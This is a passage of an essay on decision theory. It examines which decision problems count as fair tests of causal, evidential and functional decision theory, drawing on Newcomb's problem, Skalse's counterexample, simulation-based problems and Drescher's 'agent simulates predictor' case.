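Nozick's original version of the problem does not pass, because of a clause in a footnote. If the predictor expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin, she leaves box B empty. A person who takes one box because the coin landed heads then gets nothing, while a person who takes one box after thinking it over gets the million. They made the same choice and the predictor treated them differently because of how they made it. The usual repair, which Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* adopts, is to let the predictor foresee how the coin will land. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, several of them on decision theory.)

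The repair doesn't help if the coin is truly unpredictable, because the agent then has no settled decision-type, only a 50% chance of each choice. We could use that probability as the input to f, as the predictor does in Bell and colleagues' version of the problem. Nozick's clause would then look more like a harsh penalty for a policy of choosing at random than prejudice against a way of thinking. So whether the clause is unfair depends on whether randomising counts as part of what an agent does or part of how she decides.

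### Gloria and the CDT follower

Yudkowsky next describes an agent called Gloria who always has the best decision-type. The argument that nobody can beat her on decision-determined problems has three steps:

1. Because f is the same for everyone, each decision-type has a single expected utility, which doesn't depend on who has that type.
2. Gloria knows f. She finds the decision-type with the highest expected utility and makes the corresponding choice whenever she faces the decision, so that type is hers.
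3. Any other agent also has some decision-type, and its expected utility can't be higher than the highest one.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher average payoff, so Gloria takes one box. She doesn't need to believe that her choice puts money in the box. Yudkowsky suggests picturing her as a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and looks up the best row.

The argument is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. It doesn't show that Gloria is rational, and Yudkowsky is careful not to claim that it does. It also depends on her knowing f completely, while an actual agent would have to work out f for herself.

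CDT has a similar guarantee on a smaller class of problems. A problem is action-determined if, at each step, its payoffs depend on the agent only through acts she has already performed. The parking machine is an example, since it responds only to coins. In such problems, everything that depends on the agent is an effect of her acts, so a CDT follower who knows the mechanism accounts for all of it. Yudkowsky concludes that no other agent can outperform her on these problems. She also has no reason to avoid free information or to pay to bind herself in advance.

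Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because "the act she performed" can always be replaced by "the kind of choice she makes in that decision". The reverse isn't true. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor relies on a choice the agent hasn't yet made, so the problem is in Gloria's class (decision-determined) but not in CDT's (action-determined).

Both guarantees need a qualification when there are infinitely many choices. Greene points to the Satan's Apple puzzle, which involves no predictions. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another. Each slice makes her slightly better off, but taking infinitely many gets her expelled from Eden. At each offer, CDT advises her to take the slice, since one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and does worse than someone who stopped at ten. Gloria does no better, because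 there is no best number to stop at, and so no best decision-type to pick.

For finite problems, the two guarantees make the dispute over Newcomb's problem more exact. A CDT follower treats the predictor's forecast as a fixed background fact, like a gene. Yudkowsky compares her to a man who can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000, where pressing orange will also cost him a deposit of $1,000,000 on Wednesday. The man knows this but ignores it when deciding, and presses orange. Yudkowsky argues that the CDT follower likewise knows that the contents of box B depend on what sort of choice she makes, but gives this no weight. A two-boxer will reject the comparison, because pressing the orange button causes the loss on Wednesday, whereas taking both boxes doesn't cause box B to be empty.

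CDT does give its followers some reason to admire Gloria. Suppose a CDT follower named Reena learns that she will soon face a decision-determined problem, but not which one. If she resolves now to do whatever Gloria would do, her resolution will cause later predictors to make favourable forecasts. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* makes clear that Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that Reena turns herself into Gloria entirely. If Reena can rewrite her procedure at 7 a.m., she will want to take one box against a predictor who scans her brain at 8 a.m. and two boxes against one who scanned it at 6 a.m. Her resolution can't cause anything that happened at 6 a.m., so by her own standards she should follow Gloria only where the predictor has yet to get its information about her.

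Arbital generalises the pattern by matching each theory with the class of problems its followers consider fair. This could easily become circular. If supporters of every theory may call a problem fair when their theory does best on it, fairness can't help anyone choose between theories. The reply is that Gloria matches the CDT follower on CDT's own problems and also does best on many others, so the classes aren't equal.

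Arbital concedes that this is only very nearly true of actual theories. Suppose a predictor would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if FDT specifically recommended picking up a certain $20 note. The CDT follower takes the note and considers the problem fair, since she thinks anyone else who picked it up would also be $20 richer. The FDT follower leaves it and complains that the predictor has singled out her procedure. Problems like this, which depend on a specific theory's output, are the main threat to the idea that one theory could do best across the whole larger class.

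### Choices that some agents never face

On a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definition, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem isn't decision-determined, because the definition lets the mechanism refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing both boxes full. But an agent who would take both is unlikely ever to see two full boxes, so that agent's payoff depends on a decision she will probably never face. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to apply the definition this strictly. He allows that Gloria can deal with Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver is an ideal predictor, even though a traveller left in the desert never gets to decide whether to pay.

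The natural solution is to make f depend on the agent's whole policy for the problem. In the transparent version, a policy has two parts, one for a full box B and one for an empty box B. With a 99% accurate predictor, the average payoffs are:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | take both | $990,010 |
| take one box | take one box | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
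| take both | take one box | $10,010 |

Agents with the same policy have the same prospects, so Gloria's argument still works with policies in place of decision-types, and she picks the first row.

The agent in the last row is a contrarian, and a careless setup makes the problem contradictory for her. Some authors have the predictor fill box B if and only if she expects the agent to take one box, without specifying what the agent will have seen. If the predictor expects the contrarian to take one box, she fills box B, and the contrarian takes both. If the predictor expects the contrarian to take both, she leaves box B empty, and the contrarian takes one. The forecast is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is accurate. Then f has no payoff to return, and the question of fairness doesn't arise.

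The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the contradiction by barring agents from following such policies. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, offer a solution without this restriction. A causal graph shows variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it began. They mechanise the graph by giving every ordinary variable an extra point, called its mechanism, which sets the probability of each of the variable's values given the other variables that influence it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does for each thing she might observe.

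In the graph for the ordinary Newcomb problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the decision, and a chain of arrows runs from the decision rule through the mechanism of the prediction to the prediction. The decision and the prediction match because the decision rule is an ancestor of both, although no arrow joins them. Both have arrows to the payoff.

The transparent version adds an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses. If the prediction also depended on her decision, a second arrow would run the other way, and the two would form a forbidden loop. MacDermott and colleagues therefore adopt the principle that an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision rule and not on her decision. The rule then comes first, followed by the prediction, what the agent sees, her decision and her payoff.

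The contrarian no longer causes a problem, because the predictor only has to forecast what the contrarian's rule prescribes for two full boxes, which is to take both. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty. The contrarian then takes only the empty box, but the forecast about full boxes is still correct. The careless version fails even if it assumes nothing about causes, because the statistical claim that the predictor is right 99% of the time is false of the contrarian.

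### Other definitions

Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They don't require her to actually face every choice that affects the outcome, so the transparent version of Newcomb's problem qualifies. They grant that nobody has yet made the condition precise.

Defining a fair problem as one that depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand excludes some strange but possible tests. In one, a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her payment depends on behaviour rather than on anyone's theory, but it is behaviour in a different problem. Arbital uses a wider definition, saying that FDT's supporters accept a problem as fair if it depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation,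 which makes the mind reader's game fair too. But no agent can do best both against her and against Newcomb's predictor, since she pays people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem and the predictor pays people who would take one. Anyone who wants a class of problems on which a single agent can always do best therefore has reason to prefer the narrower definition.

Whether two dilemmas are different depends partly on what the agent knows. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post, discusses a similar game called Newcomb's Revenge. A predictor simulates the agent's response to Newcomb's problem and pays the real agent $1,000,000 if the simulated one takes both boxes. The real agent can also take $1,000. An FDT follower gets $1,000 and a CDT follower gets $1,001,000. The post argues that this happens only because the simulated agent is deceived about her situation. If she knew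 which game the real agent was playing, the FDT follower would take both boxes in the simulation and also get $1,001,000. Her simulated choice would then be part of the game rather than behaviour in a different dilemma. A commenter objects that a simulation with this knowledge wouldn't show how she behaves in the ordinary Newcomb problem, which is what the predictor wanted to find out.

The post also gives a reason for excluding deception and rewards for particular theories. Each problem of this kind that favours CDT has a mirror image that favours FDT, so the two cancel out if we give them equal weight. Nobody has to weight them equally, but Newcomb's problem is different, because its mirror image doesn't cancel FDT's advantage. In the mirror image, the predictor fills box B for people she expects to take both boxes. FDT followers would then take both boxes and do as well as CDT followers.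 They can adapt because this predictor responds to their choices, whereas they couldn't adapt to one who penalised them for their theory.

Greene defines a fair problem by comparing tests of decision theories to clinical trials. A trial must control for everything that affects patients apart from the treatment, and a test of decision theories must similarly control for three things. The agents' beliefs must be accurate, because a flu treatment isn't expected to cure people who mistakenly believe they have flu. The agents must have unlimited capacity to calculate, unless the test is meant to study agents with limited capacity. The test must also be theory-extensional, meaning that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. If a demon kills people for following CDT, their deaths show nothing about the merits of CDT, just as poisoning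 the patients who took a drug wouldn't show that a placebo is better.

Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional, since the predictor responds only to the choice she expects. But Greene excludes cases where she made her prediction before the agent was born. No theory the agent adopts could affect that prediction, so he thinks these cases would test whatever produced the agent rather than how well the agent decides. Yudkowsky's definitions don't have this limit.

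None of the six cases in the table below is action-determined. The other definitions disagree about four of them, even if everyone's beliefs are accurate:

| Case | Decision-determined | Fair for Yudkowsky and Soares | Fair on Arbital's wider wording | Theory-extensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical box | no | no | no | no |
| Newcomb's problem | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's coin clause | no | unclear | unclear | yes |
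| Vaccines with two genotypes | no | no | no | yes |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem | not on a strict reading | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty or prize for behaviour in another dilemma | no | no | yes | yes |

Theory-extensionality is the most permissive condition because it rules out only one kind of favouritism. A prize for blue eyes would satisfy it, and so does the vaccine case. Greene would presumably deal with genes and eye colour as a medical researcher does, by making sure the groups being compared don't differ in them. Coin-flipping is harder to classify. It isn't a decision theory, so the clause is technically theory-extensional, but it is a way of reaching a decision, and Yudkowsky wanted the way an agent reaches its decision to make no difference.

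Arbital also mentions problems in which an agent's payoff may depend on what others can prove about her behaviour. Two agents might behave identically in every situation, though only one is simple enough for others to prove how she will behave. If others cooperate only with agents whose cooperation they can prove, the simpler one does better. Such a problem is neither decision-determined nor fair on Arbital's wider wording, because how easily others can prove an agent's behaviour depends on her procedure rather than its output.

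### Is prediction an extraneous effect?

A supporter of CDT can reject all of these larger classes. As Yudkowsky himself states her case, we deliberate to find the act with the best consequences and then perform it. If deliberating also affects the world in some other way, for example because a predictor responds to it, that effect is extraneous, and people who benefit from it haven't shown that they decide well. A predictor could likewise reward people for believing that the sky is green, but nobody would revise their standards for belief as a result.

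Yudkowsky replies that the effect isn't arbitrary, because people constantly try to predict one another and act on their predictions. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has no views about rationality and just wants to know whether he will get his money. He could think of travellers as sealed boxes, some of which produce money on reaching the city. Only a predictor with a peculiar interest in beliefs would reward a belief about the sky, but anyone who deals with other people has reason to care what they will do.

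A CDT follower might answer that people mostly judge each other by reputation. Reputation rests on past acts, so CDT already takes it into account, and its followers will keep a promise today to be trusted tomorrow. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks this answer works only if reputation accounts for all of the effect. If a blush or a stammer gives the driver any further information about what the traveller will do, the problem is no longer action-determined, and he argues that CDT then gets the expected utilities wrong.

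But a small effect needn't change what anyone should do. If Newcomb's predictor is right less than 50.05% of the time, Gloria takes both boxes too. Yudkowsky's point is stronger when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much money to put into each of several plans. A slight error in the expected utilities can then slightly change the best amount.

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* raises another objection: usefulness is a causal notion, so Newcomb's predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful option. That describes the result correctly, but it isn't the rule the predictor follows, as the version of the problem with a $1,000 debt shows.

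Yudkowsky's appeal to real life shows that a theory of choice should give good advice to people whom others can partly predict, but not that their payoffs measure how well they decide. He admits that actual encounters with drivers are not strictly decision-determined, because some people blush more than others and some sincerely believe they will pay when they won't. He calls such cases decision-contaminated, meaning that the agent's decision-type is one influence among several. Being common doesn't make an influence fair, since people also treat one another differently because of age or sex, and nobody thinks this treatment tests decision-making.

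## Can any theory be best on every fair problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best on every problem, but they hope that one general-purpose theory will match or beat all its rivals on fair ones. By 2017 they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses to a rival.

Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory can be best on every fair problem. For any theory, there is a problem that looks fair but leaves the theory's followers poorer than someone else.

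### A problem for any theory

Let X be any decision theory. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either but not both. The person who set up the boxes first worked out what X permits in this problem. If X permits taking the opaque box, she left it empty. If X forbids taking it, she put $2,000 inside. The agent knows all this.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. Three cases remain, and in each of them a rival theory, Y, does better:

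1. X permits only the transparent box. The opaque box therefore holds $2,000. X's followers get $1,000, and if Y recommends the opaque box, Y's followers get $2,000.
2. X permits only the opaque box, which is therefore empty. X's followers get nothing, and if Y recommends the transparent box, Y's followers get $1,000.
3. X permits either box, perhaps by telling its followers to choose at random. The opaque box is again empty. A follower of X who takes it with probability p gets (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. If Y recommends the transparent box for certain, Y's followers always get $1,000.

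If X requires a fair coin toss, for example, its followers average $500.

When X lets its followers choose their own p, one of them may choose p = 0, always take the transparent box and do as well as anyone can. (In Skalse's paper, this follower takes the opaque box and finds $2,000 there, which contradicts the rule for filling it, but the argument doesn't depend on this mistake.) Other followers also obey X but get less, so following X isn't enough to guarantee the best result. A supporter could amend X to require the transparent box in this problem, but that would be a new theory, and someone can set up the boxes again using what it permits.

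Y has the same weakness, because it wins only when the rule for filling the box mentions X. If a theory's advice depends on what its followers believed beforehand, the rule can specify those beliefs too. A theory could avoid this problem by sometimes permitting no choice at all, as happens when it permits only choices that remain best once the agent is sure of making them. But then its followers would have no advice about which box to take.

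### Why the problem seems fair

The person who fills the opaque box only has to compute what X permits, which must be possible if anyone is able to follow X. She doesn't need to know who will choose, scan anyone's brain or predict anyone's choice. So people who dismiss Newcomb's problem because they doubt that such accurate predictors could exist can't dismiss this problem for that reason.

Rachel's defence, that Irene had better options, doesn't work here either. In Skalse's problem, everyone faces the same boxes with the same contents, and taking a given box has the same effect whoever takes it. If X permits only the transparent box, its followers leave behind $2,000 they could have had.

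The problem also meets Yudkowsky's condition of being decision-determined, because its payoffs are the same function of the choice for everyone. It is even action-determined, because nothing in it responds to a choice before the agent makes it. This seems to contradict the guarantees for CDT followers and for Gloria, the agent who always has the best decision-type.

Both guarantees assume that the agent knows what each choice pays, and Skalse's problem makes that impossible for some agents. Suppose the rule mentions CDT and a CDT follower is certain that the opaque box is full. CDT then permits taking it, so it is empty. If she is certain that it is empty, CDT forbids taking it, so it is full. She can't correctly work out the contents before deciding, however clever she is. Someone who follows another theory can treat CDT's verdict as an ordinary fact about the world and work out the contents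 from it. If the rule mentions Gloria's procedure instead, Gloria is in the same position as the CDT follower.

An FDT follower has a different difficulty when the rule mentions FDT. She takes the transparent box because she thinks the opaque box would be empty if her procedure chose otherwise. She can then infer that the opaque box holds $2,000, but she still leaves it.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* makes the limit more precise with a positive result in mathematical logic about updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT whose followers choose a whole policy at once. The paper's agents are simple programs that choose by searching for proofs about what each act would lead to. If a problem provably gives the same outcome to agents that act alike, such an agent does at least as well as a given rival, as long as its proof system can prove what the rival chooses and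 gets.

This is compatible with Skalse's argument. For each problem, some version of the proof-searching agent does best, but no single version does best on every problem, because each does badly on some fair-looking problem. A version with a stronger proof system can solve the problem on which a weaker one fails, but it fails on a different problem.

### Simulated followers

Similar problems appeared nearly a decade before Skalse's. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 forum post by drnickbone, describes two aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT.

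In the first, a truthful predictor presents the two boxes of Newcomb's problem, with the usual $1,000 in box A. She explains that before the agent came in, she simulated a TDT follower facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, she put $1,000,000 in it, and otherwise she left it empty.

A TDT follower reasons that she and the simulated agent run the same procedure, so they will choose alike. She expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so she takes one box. Followers of CDT and EDT can reconstruct her reasoning and conclude that the simulated agent took one box and that box B is full. They take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The gap is only $1,000 because that is all box A holds. If box A held almost $1,000,000, they would get nearly twice as much as she does.

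The forum post calls this problem at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, because the predictor ignores how the real agent decides. Box B is full for everyone, and everyone who takes the same boxes gets the same amount.

A TDT follower gains by switching to CDT before playing only if the simulated agent keeps using TDT. If the simulated agent also had the chance to switch, it would do so and then take both boxes, leaving the real agent with $1,000.

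The second problem has ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one box. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT follower to find out how likely such an agent is to take each box. She put the million in the box it was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie.

Ten probabilities that add up to 100% can't all be above 10%, so the TDT follower has at most a 10% chance of picking her least likely box, and therefore of winning. She reaches that limit by picking every box with equal probability, in which case the million is in box 1. Anyone who follows another theory can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT follower's chance falls to 0.1% and her rivals still always win.

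A theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) uses nearly the same arithmetic but involves no simulation. Emma assigns a probability to Dan choosing each of n boxes. She is convinced that a predictor knows these probabilities, and that the best box to choose is the lowest-numbered one to which she assigns a probability of at most 1/n. Since she knows her own probabilities, she can tell which box that is, so she must believe with probability at least 1 − 1/n that Dan will choose badly. The theorem is about an observer's beliefs rather than a contest between theories, but it suggests that the trouble isn't peculiar to TDT.

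### Choosing well and still losing

One reply is that X's advice may be right even though Y's followers get richer. Someone who turns down a lottery ticket hasn't made a mistake just because the ticket wins. Skalse admits the comparison is imperfect, since the rule about the boxes logically settles what is in them, whereas a ticket buyer can't deduce the winning number. Still, X's followers get $1,000 if X permits only the transparent box and nothing if it permits only the opaque one, so X seems right to recommend the transparent box.

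*Identity and quining in UDT*, a forum post from 2015, shows how misleading it can be to judge a theory by whether anyone beats it. The post independently describes drnickbone's first problem and asks what the correct theory, whatever it is, should recommend when the predictor has simulated one of its own followers. There are two possibilities:

| The correct theory recommends | Its followers get | The most anyone else can get |
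|---|---|---|
| one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The post argues for taking both boxes, from the viewpoint of a programmer deciding which theory to build into a machine. If the correct theory recommends two-boxing, the simulated agent takes both boxes whatever the programmer builds, so box B is empty and no design could earn more than $1,000. A commenter replies that the theory should recommend taking one box, since a million is more than a thousand.

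The commenter has the stronger argument if the aim is to make money. A theory that recommends both boxes never does worse than a rival here, but only because it makes everyone poor. Being unbeaten is therefore a doubtful measure of a theory's merit. In Skalse's problem, a theory can't even be unbeaten in this way, because its followers do worse than someone else whichever single box it recommends.

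However, if X is right to recommend the transparent box, it is hard to say that Y's followers are wrong to take the opaque one and leave with $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows, even though everyone sees the same boxes. Skalse suspects that this makes sense only if the followers of X and Y face different decision problems.

### When do two people face the same problem?

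Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two people's situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if the world could be in the same states, the same acts are available with the same consequences, and each outcome has the same utility.
- They are experientially equivalent if both people observe exactly the same things before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if both people assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

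Physical, experiential and epistemic equivalence usually occur together. In Skalse's problem, the followers of X and Y face identical boxes and know the same rule, so their situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But if they know which theories they follow, their beliefs differ. A follower of X would see taking the opaque box as a sign that X permits it, and therefore that the box is empty, while a follower of Y would not see it as a sign of anything. If theories can be compared only when their followers' situations are epistemically equivalent, this problem doesn't show that X is worse than Y.

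One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* similarly complains that everyone except the TDT follower knows they aren't the simulated agent. The TDT follower lacks this information because of the theory she follows, not because of anything she decides. Another participant agrees that this is unfair but points out that Yudkowsky's definition of fairness doesn't exclude it.

Requiring epistemic equivalence also rules out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If an EDT follower and a CDT follower know their own theories, the first expects box B to be full and the second expects it to be empty, so by this standard they face different problems. The EDT follower's greater winnings are then no evidence about who decides better. The comparison is legitimate only if neither can predict her own choice. Skalse says that some people may find this undesirable. It would be a serious loss for supporters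 of FDT, because the winnings of one-boxers are a large part of their evidence.

We could separate the two problems with a weaker requirement, that the people we compare agree only on how likely each state of the world is given each act. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because both people accept that box B is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. Skalse's problem fails it because they disagree about what taking the opaque box would indicate. The requirement also rules out drnickbone's simulation problem.

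But EDT values acts using the probability of a state given an act. A CDT follower cares how likely it is that the box is full, whatever she does, and the two people in Newcomb's problem disagree about that. She could fairly complain that the weaker requirement counts only the beliefs that matter to her opponent. Ahmed's defence of EDT against Wells, which depended on whether Eva and Casey had the same evidence when they chose, is open to much the same complaint.

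### Giving each theory its own version

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT follower, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, their CDT follower, might win it. The game appears fair by their informal definition, since the outcome depends only on how the player behaves in it, but they find it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a matching game that punishes players for acting like a copy of Carl. They say they don't know a principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

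The suggestion is easy to apply to the simulation problem. A TDT follower gets $1,000,000 when the predictor has simulated a TDT follower, while a CDT follower finds box B empty and gets $1,000 when the predictor has simulated a CDT follower.

However, if each agent faces a predictor who has simulated that agent's own theory, the result is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Box B is full for one agent and empty for the other, so the CDT follower can again say that she never had a chance at the million. The original simulation problem was awkward for TDT because everyone had the same boxes, so a supporter of CDT has no reason to accept a repair that removes this feature.

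Some problems treat the rival theories alike from the start. In a variant from the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT follower if it lands heads and a TDT follower if it lands tails. She fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated CDT follower takes both boxes and the simulated TDT follower takes one, so box B is full half the time. On average, a real TDT follower who takes one box gets $500,000, and a real CDT follower who takes both gets $501,000.

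Neither theory has a special role in this problem, and swapping their names would not obviously make it fairer. Yet CDT earns $1,000 more than TDT. If TDT also recommended taking both boxes, box B would always be empty and everybody would get $1,000. The participant who describes the case concludes that in some problems, an agent cannot do as well as the most successful agent, even by making its best possible choice.

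Another commenter denies that this is a point in CDT's favour. A theory's followers get $499,000 more on average if it recommends one box instead of two, whichever choice the other theory recommends. For example, if CDT also recommended one box, its followers would get $1,000,000 instead of $501,000. CDT gives worse advice, but TDT's followers bear half the cost because the predictor sometimes simulates a CDT follower for them too. This is convincing if we judge a theory by what would happen if it gave different advice. But a CDT follower judges her own act, and she can't now change which agent the predictor simulated or what that agent did.

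Such problems can also be set without mentioning a theory. The predictor in the ten-box problem could simulate agents drawn from a large population and put the million in the box they are least likely to take. If nearly everyone in the population happens to follow FDT, FDT followers will do badly, but the problem's description contains no name to replace. A stricter form of Greene's condition that barred mentioning any decision theory would therefore exclude Skalse's boxes but not this problem.

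### Randomising and telling copies apart

An agent can sometimes protect herself by choosing at random. The 2015 post describes a predictor who simulates a follower of X and penalises the real agent for making the same choice. If X always recommends a single option, its followers are always penalised. But suppose X tells them to choose among n options with equal probability, using random numbers that the predictor can't reproduce. Every agent then has a 1/n chance of matching the simulated one, whatever she does, so nobody does better than X's followers.

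This strategy fails in the ten-box problem because the predictor measures probabilities instead of relying on a single simulated choice. When all ten boxes are equally likely, the predictor's rule for ties still puts the million in box 1, where everyone else can find it. The TDT follower could make the location harder to work out by favouring some boxes very slightly. Her rivals would then need to know her probabilities precisely enough to identify the least likely box. But this can't improve her own chances, which are never better than the probability that she picks that box.

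An even more hostile predictor could run many copies of the agent, measure how often they choose each option, do the same for followers of X, and penalise the agent if the two sets of frequencies match. *Identity and quining in UDT* proposes giving the agent a secret random number, like a password, which her copies share but the predictor can't use. A commenter objects that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The reply is that the proposal still leaves a class of problems that includes Newcomb's problem and is much larger than the action-determined class. A secret number doesn't help with Skalse's boxes, because nobody there tries to predict or copy the agent, and a follower of X who randomises only lowers her average winnings.

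An agent can also try to show that she isn't the one the predictor simulated. For example, two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, might have identical code except for a comment that gives the program's name and doesn't affect how it runs. The predictor announces that she simulated Alice and shows the code. Alice can't tell herself apart from the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob sees the difference in the comment, infers that he can't be the simulated program, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

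drnickbone's original question was whether a single theory could do best on all fair problems, and this doesn't rescue that idea. Each exact version of TDT still has a problem in which the predictor has simulated that very version. The predictor can also defeat Bob by announcing only that she simulated some TDT follower. Bob might then be the simulated agent, so he should take one box.

Exploiting tiny differences may also make cooperation harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. TDT followers can cooperate when they think their decisions are linked. If Alice and Bob treat a stray comment as proof that their decisions are separate, they will both defect, and they can cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

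A participant in the 2012 discussion thinks Bob can avoid this loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each see a program identical to their own except for the comment. Their positions are symmetrical, so they should reach the same decision, and both can cooperate. In the simulation problem, the simulated Alice faces a simulation of Alice, while Bob faces a simulation of someone else. Bob's choice doesn't affect Alice's, so he can safely take the extra $1,000. That seems right, but Bob has to work out when a difference between two programs matters, which is part of the open problem of saying which facts depend on a procedure's output.

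### When more computing power leaves an agent poorer

In 2010 Gary Drescher, who also devised the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, proposed a case in which a powerful reasoner does worse than a weak one. It has become known as "agent simulates predictor". A UDT follower faces the usual two boxes. The predictor isn't able to simulate her in detail and relies on a general understanding of UDT and of how much the agent can compute. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor completely. The reasoning then goes as follows:

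1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what she forecast.
2. Since the agent now knows the forecast, she no longer treats it as depending on her choice. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
3. The predictor knows enough about the agent to foresee both of these steps, so she expects two-boxing and leaves box B empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows that box B is empty. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

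If she had been unable to simulate the predictor, she would have treated its forecast as depending on her procedure, taken one box and received the million.

A formal version shows how the weaker predictor can be certain of the agent's choice. The agent searches through all proofs up to some enormous length and picks the act with the highest payoff she can prove. The predictor can search only much shorter proofs, but has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor reasons that the agent will discover that box B contains some amount, b dollars, and will therefore prove that one-boxing pays b and two-boxing pays b + 1,000. The agent would take one box only if she also proved that one-boxing pays more than b + 1,000. If the agent then took one box, her two proofs about one-boxing would contradict each other, and the axiom rules that out. So the predictor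 can conclude that the agent will take both boxes without running the agent's long search.

The agent's power doesn't always hurt her. If her proof system can prove that everything the predictor proves is true, she can prove that box B is full exactly when she takes one box, so she takes one box. In the version where she loses, she can't even prove that the predictor's reasoning is consistent, so someone might say she is right to take both boxes, given what she can prove.

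In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong is inclined to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that Newcomb's problem is fair. But in Drescher's problem, the predictor can reliably forecast only agents whose procedures are simple enough for her to analyse. If two agents would both take one box, she might fill box B for the simpler one and leave it empty for the other. So the problem isn't algorithm-invariant and fails Yudkowsky's condition, which Skalse's boxes satisfy.

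Wei Dai, who worked on UDT, replies that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that Drescher's problem captures something about bargaining. In Dai's example, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars she wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. If one player knows that her opponent can predict her choice, she writes down 9. The opponent foresees this and can do no better than write down 1, so the better predictor gets $1 and the other player gets $9.

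Leong answers that real situations can be unfair, and that others may have reason to get rid of an agent who becomes too rational. Leong thinks a class of fair problems should be one on which a single procedure can always achieve the best result. Defining such classes has been useful, since one class led to CDT and another to TDT. Dai sees no point in a definition that excludes a problem a good theory might solve, and would instead look for the theory with the best trade-offs across the problems that people and their AI systems will actually face.

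Leong and Dai disagree partly about what "fair" is for and partly about a factual question. Leong suspects that any theory that does well on problems like Drescher's must do badly on others. Dai thinks a theory could avoid this by first identifying the kind of problem it faces and then applying the method that works best on that kind. The combined theory would still lose on its own version of Skalse's boxes, but this matters less to someone who wants good trade-offs than to someone who wants an unbeaten theory.

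Another participant suggests that Drescher's problem becomes fair if it is repeated many times. Suppose each new predictor can study all the earlier rounds and learns from them as a good statistician would. The predictors will eventually expect an agent who consistently takes one box to do so again, even if they can't understand her code. After enough rounds, only her policy affects what she gets. In a single encounter, she has no such record. Even an agent with Dai's combined theory, who would recognise Drescher's problem and take one box, finds box B empty if the predictor can't follow her reasoning.

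## Should a test compare acts or procedures?

Every clinical trial needs an independent variable, the factor that researchers change to see what difference it makes. In a drug trial, that factor is the drug. In a test of decision-making, which Greene compares to a clinical trial, it could be the act a person performs or the theory she uses to choose it. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they have different independent variables in mind, and that arguing about how to define expected utility is a distraction.

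### Experiments on paper

Greene's experiments are thought experiments, so their results follow from the description of the case. But decision problems usually describe what an agent believes, and it isn't obvious how to experiment on a belief. Nozick originally specified only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Her confidence might be misplaced, so the description doesn't strictly determine what anyone would earn.

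Greene's procedure deals with this in three steps:

1. Describe everything the agent believes that bears on the decision, including the probabilities and what causes what.
2. Construct a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and she has unlimited capacity to calculate.
3. Work out the average payoffs in that situation for different acts or for different theories.

When decision theorists say that one-boxers are richer on average, they are implicitly talking about an imaginary population for whom the predictor is reliable.

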